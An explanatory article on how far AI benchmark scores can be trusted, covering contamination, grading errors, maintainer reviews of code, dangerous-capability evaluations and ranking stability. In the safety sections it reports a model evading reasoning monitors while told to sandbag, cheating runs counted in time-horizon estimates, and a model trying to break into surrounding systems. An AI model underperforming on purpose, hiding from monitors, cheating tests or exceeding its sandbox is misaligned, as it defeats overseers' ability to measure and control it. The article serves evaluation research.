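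Neither gap is evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. If it had, at least part of the advantage should have carried over to Epoch AI's tests, whereas differences in computation and harness would produce this kind of drop. But a developer that can see the problems can also benefit in ways that are harder to detect. Without training on them, it can choose prompts and settings that work well on them, or use them to decide which version of a model to release. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the current benchmark.

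### Failed confirmations and unpublished results

The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that, in outside tests, the released o3 also did significantly worse on ARC Prize's puzzles than the preview version had in December 2024. As with Maverick and o3's FrontierMath score, the developer had publicized a result from a version that customers did not get.

These cases don't show how often outside tests fail to confirm published scores, because failures are more likely to make news. Published figures also often agree. On AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, OpenAI's launch table and Anthropic's, as Vellum reproduces it, give the same scores for Fable 5.1 (31.4%) and Opus 5 (26.9%). Anthropic's score for GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.6%, is higher than OpenAI's 18.1%. The identical scores may come from the same source, though, in which case they are not independent confirmations.

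Omitted results are even harder to count. OpenAI's table has 40 rows, and Fable 5.1 has a score in only 17 of them. Astra does better in 15 of those, and Fable 5.1 does better in the other two, Humanity's Last Exam and Artificial Analysis's general index. Many of the gaps have an innocent explanation. Some tests are OpenAI's own, and it left the Fable models out of three biology and chemistry tests because they refuse most of the questions. But the table also has no Fable 5.1 score for Artificial Analysis's coding index, where Astra has 67.0. According to TNW, Fable 5.1 leads that index with 70. Fable 5.1 was only days old at the time, so OpenAI may not have had the score when it prepared the table.

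## What a sound score says about real work and about safety

A benchmark score shows how well a model does the benchmark's tasks if the test questions never leaked, the grading is correct, the model did the work itself, and the developer reported the result fairly. Even such a score may have low construct validity, meaning that it is weak evidence of a wider ability such as reasoning or software engineering.

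### From school arithmetic to "reasoning"

A claim that a model can reason depends on several choices by the people who built the test. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes how benchmark makers name an ability, choose tasks that should require it, decide how to score the answers, and interpret the results. GSM8K, a set of school word problems, is meant to test multi-step mathematical reasoning, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the key.

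Solving these problems also takes reading comprehension and arithmetic. A model that plans a solution correctly but makes a multiplication error gets no credit, which looks like a failure of reasoning. GSM8K's creators gave their own model a calculator to avoid this, but the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so other evaluators may leave it out.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but a high score can mislead people who treat it as evidence of logical reasoning in general. A model could solve every problem in GSM8K and still fail to find the flaw in a legal argument or to weigh conflicting medical evidence, which most people would also call reasoning.

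Even within mathematics, the source of a benchmark's problems can limit what its scores show. Students take AIME, an American competition, without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence that a model can calculate with large numbers.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

To find out how common such gaps are, Bean and colleagues, an Oxford-led team, started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. The team narrowed these to 2,189 with a keyword search, then to 522 by using GPT-4o mini to remove clearly unsuitable papers. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. For each benchmark, an expert answered 21 questions about its definitions, tasks, scoring and claims.

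Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has many possible meanings. That left about 41% of the benchmarks with a definition that most researchers would accept. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the test measured the intended ability, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Some of the differences in the other papers were probably too large to be due to chance, but readers have to work out for themselves which ones are reliable.

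These percentages are approximate. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and everything after 2024, and it does not cover FrontierMath or Humanity's Last Exam. It therefore describes academic practice better than it describes the tests companies now report when they launch models.

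### Working code that maintainers would reject

Software is a good place to measure the gap between a test and real work because open-source projects have maintainers, programmers who decide which changes to accept. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by five AI models. Nearly all had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning add it to the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

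The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human repairs and approved only 68%, although the projects had once accepted all of them. METR therefore divided the models' merge rates by 0.68, so that a model whose changes were accepted as often as the human ones would score 100%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the benchmark score, compared with 34.9 points without it. These gaps imply that the models passed the hidden tests on about 58% of the tasks, while maintainers would have merged their changes on about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR's summary is that roughly half of the passing changes were unfit to merge.

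The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human repairs. The 68% has a standard error of about 7 points, which METR left out of its error bars. If the true figure were 61%, the average gap would be about 20 points, and if it were 75%, about 27, so an error of this size would change the gap but not eliminate it.

Some of the rejected changes did not fix the reported problem or broke other code. Others worked but were wordy or ignored the project's conventions. METR thinks better instructions could resolve many of these problems. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises the code after a review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the results may not apply to current models.

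### Putting the maintainer's standard into the grader

FrontierCode tries to grade code by this stricter standard. Its developer, Cognition, sells a coding agent called Devin. According to *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 maintainers built the first version's 150 tasks from their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each. That is at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person.

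The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points of quality. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and one that passes them all earns a weighted share of the marks. Graders run ordinary tests and check that the agent hasn't altered unrelated files and that any tests it wrote fail on the original, faulty code. A language model adapts the graders' tests to the agent's code so that they don't reject a good solution over a function's name, as some SWE-bench tasks do.

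One task was to write a function called LOG_WARNING that handles every warning a program prints. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first through the new function and printed the rest directly. The output was identical, so the solution would pass a test of the program's behaviour. But if someone later changed LOG_WARNING to write to a file, the remaining lines would still go to the screen. The maintainer had classed this flaw as a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

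Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) covers 55% more projects, has larger tasks and puts more weight on requirements that a user would leave unsaid. For example, if the request describes a bug in one part of the code and a related part has the same bug, a thorough agent should fix both. Cognition contrasts this with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0 whose instructions spell out what the software must support, what it may omit and how fast it must run.

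The stricter standard lowered every score in Cognition's comparison of the two latest versions, though by very different amounts.

| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Drop from version 1.1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 26.5 |

The share of Claude Opus 5.5's changes that passed all the blockers must be at least as high as its score of 45.5%, because even acceptable changes can lose marks for quality. If acceptable changes earned 85% of the marks on average, for example, about 54% of its changes would have passed. The score is therefore not the percentage of changes that maintainers would merge.

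It is also unclear how many other maintainers would agree with the blockers. METR's reviewers turned down almost a third of human repairs that their own projects had accepted, so a fixed list of requirements probably includes some personal preferences. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* also notes that models ran in several agent harnesses, so some of the differences between models may come from that software.

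### Where scores and usefulness rise together

METR's results suggest that large differences in benchmark scores carry over to real work, and METR does not claim that benchmarks are useless for comparing models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 51 changes that passed the tests, compared with 30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the maintainers would also have merged many more of its changes. Smaller differences were less informative. Claude Opus 4 had 60 passing changes, but its merge rate was hardly higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. GPT-5 had 61 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse.

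A model can also be good at isolated tasks without making people faster. In another METR study, from early 2025, experienced open-source developers took longer when they used AI, although the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified on their own. That result is now old, but it compares the benchmark with how long work takes, which matters to employers.

Scores and useful results have risen together more closely in mathematics than in software. OpenAI released its solutions to many open problems only a month after a model saturated FrontierMath Tier 4. One likely reason is that a correct proof is what mathematicians want, whereas code that passes its tests may still be hard to maintain.

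In computer security, further tests confirmed a real ability behind a public score that may have been inflated. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have leaked, OpenAI built a newer version of the test using recently disclosed browser flaws. Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this version, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found more unknown flaws and built working attacks.

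### How tests affect safeguards and release

OpenAI ran those security tests to decide what precautions Astra needed. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at this level. The company delayed parts of its development and release, added monitoring that can stop the model mid-task, and at first gave only a small group of testers access to its advanced security abilities.

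Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also sets thresholds, such as whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. Earlier versions put much weight on whether a test could rule out a danger. The reasoning was that a dangerous task requires certain simpler skills, so a model that lacks them cannot yet do the task, though a model that has them may still be unable to do it.

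Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass a test 98% of the time, and a model without it would pass 20% of the time. If the new model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20% to 0.6%. Now suppose models have improved in general, so even those without the dangerous ability pass 90% of the time. If the new model passes, as nearly all now do, the chance rises only from 20% to 21%.

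A saturated test can no longer provide reassurance that a model is safe, though it does not show that the model is dangerous. Developers then need a harder test or a different kind of evidence.

### What replaced the saturated tests

By early 2026, most of Anthropic's tests of whether a model could automate AI research were saturated. Its case that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do so rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. The survey's key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it.

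Five employees at first gave answers other than the lowest option, "Unlikely", which was defined as a chance below 50%. Anthropic contacted them and reported that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never answered the original question directly. The survey was also imprecise, because an employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it close to zero would both have chosen "Unlikely".

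METR found this evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Evidence from public use is valuable, but it comes too late to inform the decision to release a model. METR's review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says Anthropic removed nothing.

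Anthropic faced the same difficulty in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview. In the system card, the safety report that developers publish with a new model, Anthropic says the model saturated many of the most concrete tests. It instead checked whether the trend in performance across models was accelerating, a measure it calls noisy and backward-looking, and collected reports from staff, which it calls subjective. It concluded that catastrophic risk remained low, but disclosed that late in the process it had found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model.

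To assess biological risks, Anthropic used experts and uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a task. In one trial, biology PhD graduates used the model to plan catastrophic scenarios, and every plan had critical flaws. Experts given the same kind of task consistently produced largely feasible plans. Such a trial measures the danger more directly than exam questions do. But it takes so long that Anthropic had to run it on an earlier version of the model and rely on automated tests to show that the later version was comparable.

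Anthropic again combined several kinds of judgement in its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1. It compared the model with its own researchers, considered whether the model's effect on the pace of research fitted the existing trend, and cited outside testing by METR. It concluded, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons.

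The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the threshold for that judgement had recently changed from a model that could "significantly help" people to develop new weapons to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic had said in April that it would probably revise the wording, which makes the change look less like a response to a model reaching the old threshold. Its reason was that many models already helped such people in the loose sense of making them more productive. The explanation is reasonable, though the new wording allows a model to give substantial help without crossing the threshold.

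According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's standard tests of responses to risky requests had become relatively saturated, so it now uses difficult conversations based on real use instead, including many that earlier models handled badly. OpenAI also dropped two tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document are meant to take control of an agent.

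### Errors that raise a score and errors that lower it

An inflated score is usually the bigger worry for customers, but a score that is too low can do more harm when developers test for dangerous abilities.

| Source of error | Effect on the measured ability | Possible result for a safety decision |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers, lax tests, cheating counted as success | Too high | Unnecessary safeguards or delay |
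| Wrong answer keys, overly strict tests, refusals, tight limits, a poor harness | Too low | Missing safeguards |
| Deliberate underperformance | Too low | Missing safeguards |

OpenAI expects Astra's safeguards to slow or block some legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. But if missing a danger would do 100 times as much harm as adding an unnecessary safeguard, the safeguard is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. A survey whose lowest answer is "below 50%" cannot show whether the chance is above that threshold. METR suggested adding an option for less than 1%.

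SWE-bench Verified shows how an ordinary grading error can become a safety problem. OpenAI tracks software engineering ability as part of its Preparedness Framework, and in early 2026 faulty tasks helped keep the best scores near 81%. Anyone who took those scores as the limit of the models' ability would have underestimated the models.

Developers can reduce this kind of error by trying to get the model's best performance. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic provided tools, improved the prompts after failures, and tested a version that did not refuse harmful requests. It then reported the highest score from several versions of the model. This would be misleading in an advertisement, but it is a sensible precaution when testing for dangerous capabilities.

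Cheating raises a similar issue. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted runs in which the model cheated. The lower figure counts those runs as failures, so it is safer for a customer who needs honest work. A safety team has more reason to consider the higher figure, because the model might have been able to complete those tasks honestly.

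A model might also hide what it can do. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on tests without being noticed, the model evaded the monitors that read its reasoning. This result doesn't show that Astra underperforms on purpose without being told to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists two related limits of its own assessment: models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, and they may recognize tests more often than it believes.

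The danger reverses again when a test measures safe behaviour instead of ability. Astra resisted 99.79% of one set of prompt injections, up from 96.23%, so about one eighteenth as many attacks succeeded. If those attacks are easier than the ones real attackers use, the high score makes the model look safer than it is. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

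### What the EU asks of evaluations

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate those models using standardized, up-to-date methods. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model fail. A plain-language summary of *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, quotes the Act as calling for "appropriate technical tools and benchmarks". That phrase doesn't specify which benchmarks are appropriate, which avoids a fixed list of tests that would soon become outdated but gives developers a good deal of influence over the choice.

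The EU's code of practice goes further by requiring that results be reproducible and hold under real-world conditions as well as within the test. A coding benchmark could give reproducible results that do not hold in real projects, as METR's comparison with maintainers suggests. A saturated test of a dangerous ability could easily be reproducible, since every strong model would pass it each time. To use the result as evidence of safety, a developer would also have to show that a dangerous model would probably have scored differently.

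## Whether model rankings hold when scores do not

Someone choosing between models may only need to know which is better, and a flawed test can sometimes show that. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt accepts most of the usual complaints about benchmarks, including gaming, overfitting to the test set and poor transfer to the real world. Hardt argues that the order of the models often carries over from one dataset to another, even though accuracy figures rarely do, and therefore sees rankings as the main scientific product of benchmarks. Hardt has reservations about applying this defence to language models and, according to Quanta Magazine, considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable.

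### New photographs, almost the same order

The historical evidence comes from image recognition. By 2019 researchers had spent almost ten years adjusting models to do well on the same test images from ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a smaller benchmark. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues made new versions of both test sets, following the original steps as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, the original source, and paid online workers to check them using the original instructions.

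All the models scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet drop was equivalent to about five years of progress. But the models' ranking hardly changed, as six of the ImageNet models illustrate.

| Model | Old score | New score | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
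| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

PNASNet lost first place to NASNet, but its original lead was only 0.4 points, which is within the margin of error. The new ImageNet scores lay close to a straight line:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A 10-point lead on the old images became one of about 11 points on the new ones. If later models had gained by fitting those particular old images, their leads would have shrunk. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

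### A test built to be different

Recht's team tried to copy ImageNet, whereas Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, built a dataset of the same size to be as unlike it as possible. Its 1,000 categories, with 1,000 images each, include none of ImageNet's. Software chose the images from a web crawl by their captions, and nobody checked the labels. A classifier trained to tell the two datasets apart correctly identified which one a picture came from 97% of the time.

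Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known model designs from scratch on the new images, with the same tuning budget for each. Accuracy ranged from about 40% to 60%, compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the nine designs ranked in the same order. Their relative gains over AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, also matched. The best design was about 1.5 times as accurate as AlexNet on both datasets.

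The labels in ImageNot contain many errors, and a short calculation explains why these need not change the order. Suppose random labels replace a share 1 − α of the correct ones. A model with true accuracy s then scores on average

αs + (1 − α)p

where p is the chance of matching a random label. Since p is the same for every model, the noise shrinks the gaps between models but keeps their order. If a fifth of the labels are random, a 5-point lead becomes a 4-point lead. Errors that favour particular models, such as a wrong answer that some of them have memorized, can still change the order.

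Nine milestone models from a decade of research are also easy to keep in order because most of their scores are far apart. *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?* (2021) compared 500 designs and found a medium or strong correlation between their results on ImageNet and on four other datasets. On three more, some of the designs that scored best on ImageNet did extremely badly. *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023) found that on most of the practical datasets it examined, 10 extra points on ImageNet went with less than half a point of improvement. The gains were larger for wildlife-camera photographs and for microscope images of proteins. The ImageNet ranking therefore held on many image tasks, but anyone with an unusual task still had to test the models on it.

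### Rewording the questions

Small changes to language benchmarks produce a similar pattern. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reworded the questions in a range of benchmarks, which lowered most models' accuracy but largely preserved their ranking. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector work, had 15 models summarize legal texts under three different prompts. More specific prompts raised all the scores. Models in the middle of the ranking often switched positions, but the best and worst groups remained separate.

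Five leading models also kept their order on the stricter version of FrontierCode, although their scores fell by very different amounts. This is a fairly weak test because the same company built both versions to measure the same ability. Rankings on different benchmarks agree much less.

### Models that have practised more

In the ImageNot experiment, every design trained on the same images, whereas language model developers each choose their own training. One model may therefore have trained on far more exam-style questions than another, even if no test item leaked. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider this cheating. They compare it to altitude training, which helped some runners at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City and which the organizers of later Games did not ban.

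They tested 56 open models on MMLU and GSM8K, dividing them into those trained before and after November 2023, around when developers' reports began to mention such practice. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the equation

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θN

Here C is the computation used in training, r is the score from guessing, α is how quickly accuracy rises with computation, and c is the point where that rise begins. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computation. This lead was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

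The researchers then trained every model on the same practice questions before testing it again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. Older models improved the most, and the newer models' lead fell to 0.5 points on both tests, too little to distinguish from zero.

Leaked answers are an unlikely explanation for the newer models' original lead, because that lead depended on the format of the questions. In the usual version of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the model is not given a list of options, and the evaluator checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation. Newer models had no clear advantage in this format. When the researchers presented the same questions with lettered options, newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Removing the lettered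 options from MMLU cut their lead there from about 7 points to less than 1. Newer models seem to have become better at multiple-choice tests without gaining much knowledge.

Equal practice also changed the comparison between developers. At first, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly ahead of Meta's Llama 2, while the Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI did no better than guessing. After the same practice, all three families performed about equally well for the computation used to train them. Newer models could still be the better choice. In the study, Llama 3 8B nearly matched the much larger Llama 2 70B, which costs far more to run.

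### What equal practice costs

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied the same idea to 61 open models and 24 benchmarks. They measured how well two rankings agree with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if the orders are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If there are no ties, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order is

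(1 + τ) / 2

Without extra training, the rank correlation τ between benchmarks averaged 0.52, so two benchmarks typically agreed on which model was better for 76% of model pairs. Even GSM8K and MathQA, which both test mathematics, had a τ of only 0.55. When every model first trained on each benchmark's own practice questions, the average rose to 0.76, or agreement on 88% of model pairs, and τ between the two mathematics benchmarks rose to 0.84. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

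The researchers also ranked the models by how well they predicted ordinary text written in 2025, which none of them could have trained on before their release. Giving every model the same practice raised the agreement between this ranking and the benchmark rankings from 0.48 to 0.74. Leaked questions cannot explain this agreement. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of it probably comes from large models beating small ones. The results are weaker evidence about how a few closely matched frontier models rank.

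The method takes a lot of computation, since the study needed 1,464 separately trained models, each trained with the best of several settings. It also requires practice questions, which many newer benchmarks lack, and access to train the models, which some companies restrict. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) replaces the practice questions with reinforcement learning at test time. This also brought the GSM8K and MathQA rankings closer together, but the evaluator must still be able to modify the model.

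If rankings carry over after models get equal practice, evaluators could save money by running fewer benchmarks. Zhang notes in *Why LLM Benchmarking is Broken and How to Fix It* that running one large model on the multi-task benchmark HELM took 4,200 GPU hours. However, testing after equal practice measures how good a model can become with further training. That helps a company that plans to train the model, but a customer who will use it as sold needs to know how it performs without extra training.

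### When an average works like an election

Many leaderboards combine several tasks into one ranking. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) compares this to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Some benchmarks average the scores, while others, such as HELM, count how often each model beats another on a task.

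Some benchmarks use only the order of the models on each task. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining such orders can always meet three conditions: a model that ranks above another on every task also ranks above it overall, no single task decides the overall ranking, and the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are included. Counting wins fails the third condition. Suppose five tasks rank three models as follows.

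| Tasks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | A | B | C |
| 4 and 5 | B | C | A |

If only A and B are on the leaderboard, A leads by three wins to two. Then somebody adds C, a weak model that loses to B on every task. B gains five wins against C, but A gains only three. B now leads by seven wins to six, although neither A nor B has changed.

Adding a model cannot change the others' average scores, but label errors in one task can reverse a ranking based on averages, even when the order of the models on every task stays the same. Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points on four tasks and B leads A by 10 points on a fifth. B's average is then 0.4 points higher. If half the labels in the fifth task are replaced with random ones, B still leads there, but only by about 5 points, and A's average becomes about 0.6 points higher.

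Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could disturb the rankings on 18 benchmarks. Among the seven that average scores across tasks, those whose tasks ranked models more differently were easier to disturb, with a correlation of 0.96. In the worst case, noise reversed the order of 54% of model pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which had six very different tasks, but 12% on SuperGLUE, whose eight tasks are more alike. On more than half of the 11 benchmarks that count wins, adding weaker models could move at least one leading model by at least half the length of the ranking.

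Ordinary changes would disrupt the rankings less. The study used an algorithm that searched for the most disruptive noise and could randomize up to about 99% of a task's labels, which nearly deletes the task. When at least half of the labels had to stay unchanged, the share of reversed pairs on the Open LLM Leaderboard fell to 13%. The study also used only the top 100 of thousands of models, and models with similar scores are easier to reorder.

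A benchmark made up of similar tasks gives a stable ranking, but only of a narrow ability. If the tasks are diverse and the models have different strengths, the overall winner depends on how the benchmark's makers weight the tasks. In that case, the separate scores are more useful to a customer with a particular job in mind.

### One scale for many benchmarks

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines tests that no single model has taken in full. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduces the method, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. It is a form of item response theory, the statistics behind many school examinations. A common version of the equation is

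expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

Suppose a is 1 for two benchmarks. Model X scores 50% on the easy one and model Y scores 50% on the hard one, but neither has taken the other's test. A third model has taken both, scoring 88% on the easy benchmark and 50% on the hard one. By the equation, the hard benchmark is 2 units more difficult, so Y is 2 units more able than X. Models that have taken both tests link the benchmarks in this way, so the index can track progress over years in which one benchmark after another saturates.

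According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, the index covers coding, mathematics, agent tasks, knowledge and writing. Its scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, but the 20-point gap does not represent a particular amount of useful work. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) contrasts the index with METR's time horizon, which is easier to interpret but cannot combine as many benchmarks.

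The method summarizes each model with one number. This is a reasonable approximation, since a single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in the scores of the 61 open models before equal practice and 86% afterwards. But a model that is excellent at coding and poor at writing gets a middling number that describes neither skill. The estimate can also be too high if a developer publishes mostly its good results.

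Independent data support the broad order of model rankings. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compared Epoch AI's index with one built from different benchmarks. Across 118 model versions, the two indexes had a correlation of 0.95, and their rankings 0.97. A prediction of one index from the other would still typically be off by √(1 − 0.95²), or about 0.31 standard deviations. The best models were improving by about 1.2 standard deviations per year, so that error equals roughly three months of frontier progress, which is enough to reorder models released in the same season.

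Combining benchmarks reduces some errors far more than others. Let e be the typical error that is specific to one benchmark, b the typical error that affects a model on all of them, and k the number of benchmarks. The typical error of a simple average is

√(b² + e²/k)

If a model's scores on 16 benchmarks have independent errors of 5 points each, their average is off by only about 1.3 points. If the scores also share an error of 3 points, the average is off by about 3.3 points, and adding more benchmarks cannot bring that below 3. A leak or a faulty answer key in one test therefore has little effect on an average across many tests. Extra practice with multiple-choice questions or a developer's habit of reporting results from its best settings can raise a model's scores on many tests at once, and averaging does not remove either effect.

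### Which leads to believe

A lead of a point or less on one benchmark is weak evidence even when the overall ranking is stable. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rebuilt five established benchmarks from 30% to 70% of their items, taking into account which items favoured particular model families. The new rankings agreed closely with the originals (τ between 0.86 and 0.97). But when two models from different developers had originally scored within a point of each other, they changed places in 22% to 48% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On four of the five benchmarks, these reversals were 17 to 29 percentage points more common than with a matched random choice of items, so having fewer questions was not the only cause.

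Large score differences between models can carry over to real decisions. *RehearsalBench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the effects of changes at a company, compared how 12 models ranked on the benchmark with how they ranked on changes that real companies had made. The rank correlation was 0.92. The same five models led both lists and the same three came last, but Claude Sonnet fell from second to fifth because the scores in the middle were close.

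Arena's general ranking put only 60% of model pairs in the same order as the real company changes did, while ranking the models by price alone got 67% right. A stable ranking on a popular leaderboard can therefore poorly predict how models rank on a specialized task.

A lead on several independent tests is stronger evidence than a small lead on one. If two models were equally good, the same one would lead on all of five independent tests only one time in 16, and on all of eight only one time in 128. But tests with different names may not be independent. Five multiple-choice benchmarks may all reward practice with that format, and five scores from one company may all depend on the same generous settings.

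In OpenAI's launch table, GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 in 15 of 17 comparisons. Luck is a poor explanation, because if the models were equally good and the tests independent, a result at least that lopsided would occur less than once in 400 times. But OpenAI chose the benchmarks and the settings for its own model, which could tilt many of the comparisons in the same direction. The same result from several evaluators with no stake in either company would be much stronger evidence that Astra is the better model.

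## Which repairs work, and for how long

Each benchmark repair addresses only some faults. Keeping a test secret, for example, doesn't correct errors in its answer key. Researchers have measured the effects of some repairs but have only proposed others.

### Keeping the questions secret

A held-out test protects against contamination only while its owner keeps the questions private. The safest arrangement is for the developer to give the model to the test's owner, who runs it privately, but Al-Lawati and colleagues point out that this is often infeasible for proprietary models. If the owner instead sends the questions to the developer's servers, the developer receives the whole test, and the owner has to trust the developer not to use the questions. TRUCE, a system for private benchmarking, can run the model on the questions in a secure computing environment.

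Keeping questions secret makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could check GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam because the questions were public, whereas FrontierMath's faulty problems stayed in use until Epoch AI looked for them itself. The test's owner may also limit how often people can run it, or charge fees that small open-source projects cannot afford.

Every score the owner of a secret test reports reveals a little about the answers. Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a developer submits 400 sheets of random answers and learns only the total score of each. The developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, then takes the majority answer to each question. After the reversals, the individual sheets average only about 51.3%, but the combined sheet will score about 69%. The developer has learned nothing about the subject and would still score 50% on a new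 test.

A developer who uses a secret test to choose between versions of a model can accidentally inflate the reported score. Suppose 50 equally good versions take the same 500 questions and score about 80%. If their results have a correlation of 0.5, luck alone will put the best score almost 3 points too high on average. The test's owner can prevent this by limiting submissions or by keeping fresh questions for the final comparison.

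Reusing a test may do less harm in practice than in these examples. Researchers tuned image-recognition models on the same ImageNet test for almost ten years, yet the models ranked in nearly the same order on new photographs. Keeping a test private does not seem to delay saturation, though the study that compared private and public tests included only four private ones.

### Replacing the questions regularly

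LiveBench and LiveCodeBench keep adding new questions, so an evaluator can test a model on questions published after its training data ended. Al-Lawati and colleagues warn that new questions soon end up in developers' training data. Each edition is therefore uncontaminated only for models that finished training before its release, and later models need a new one.

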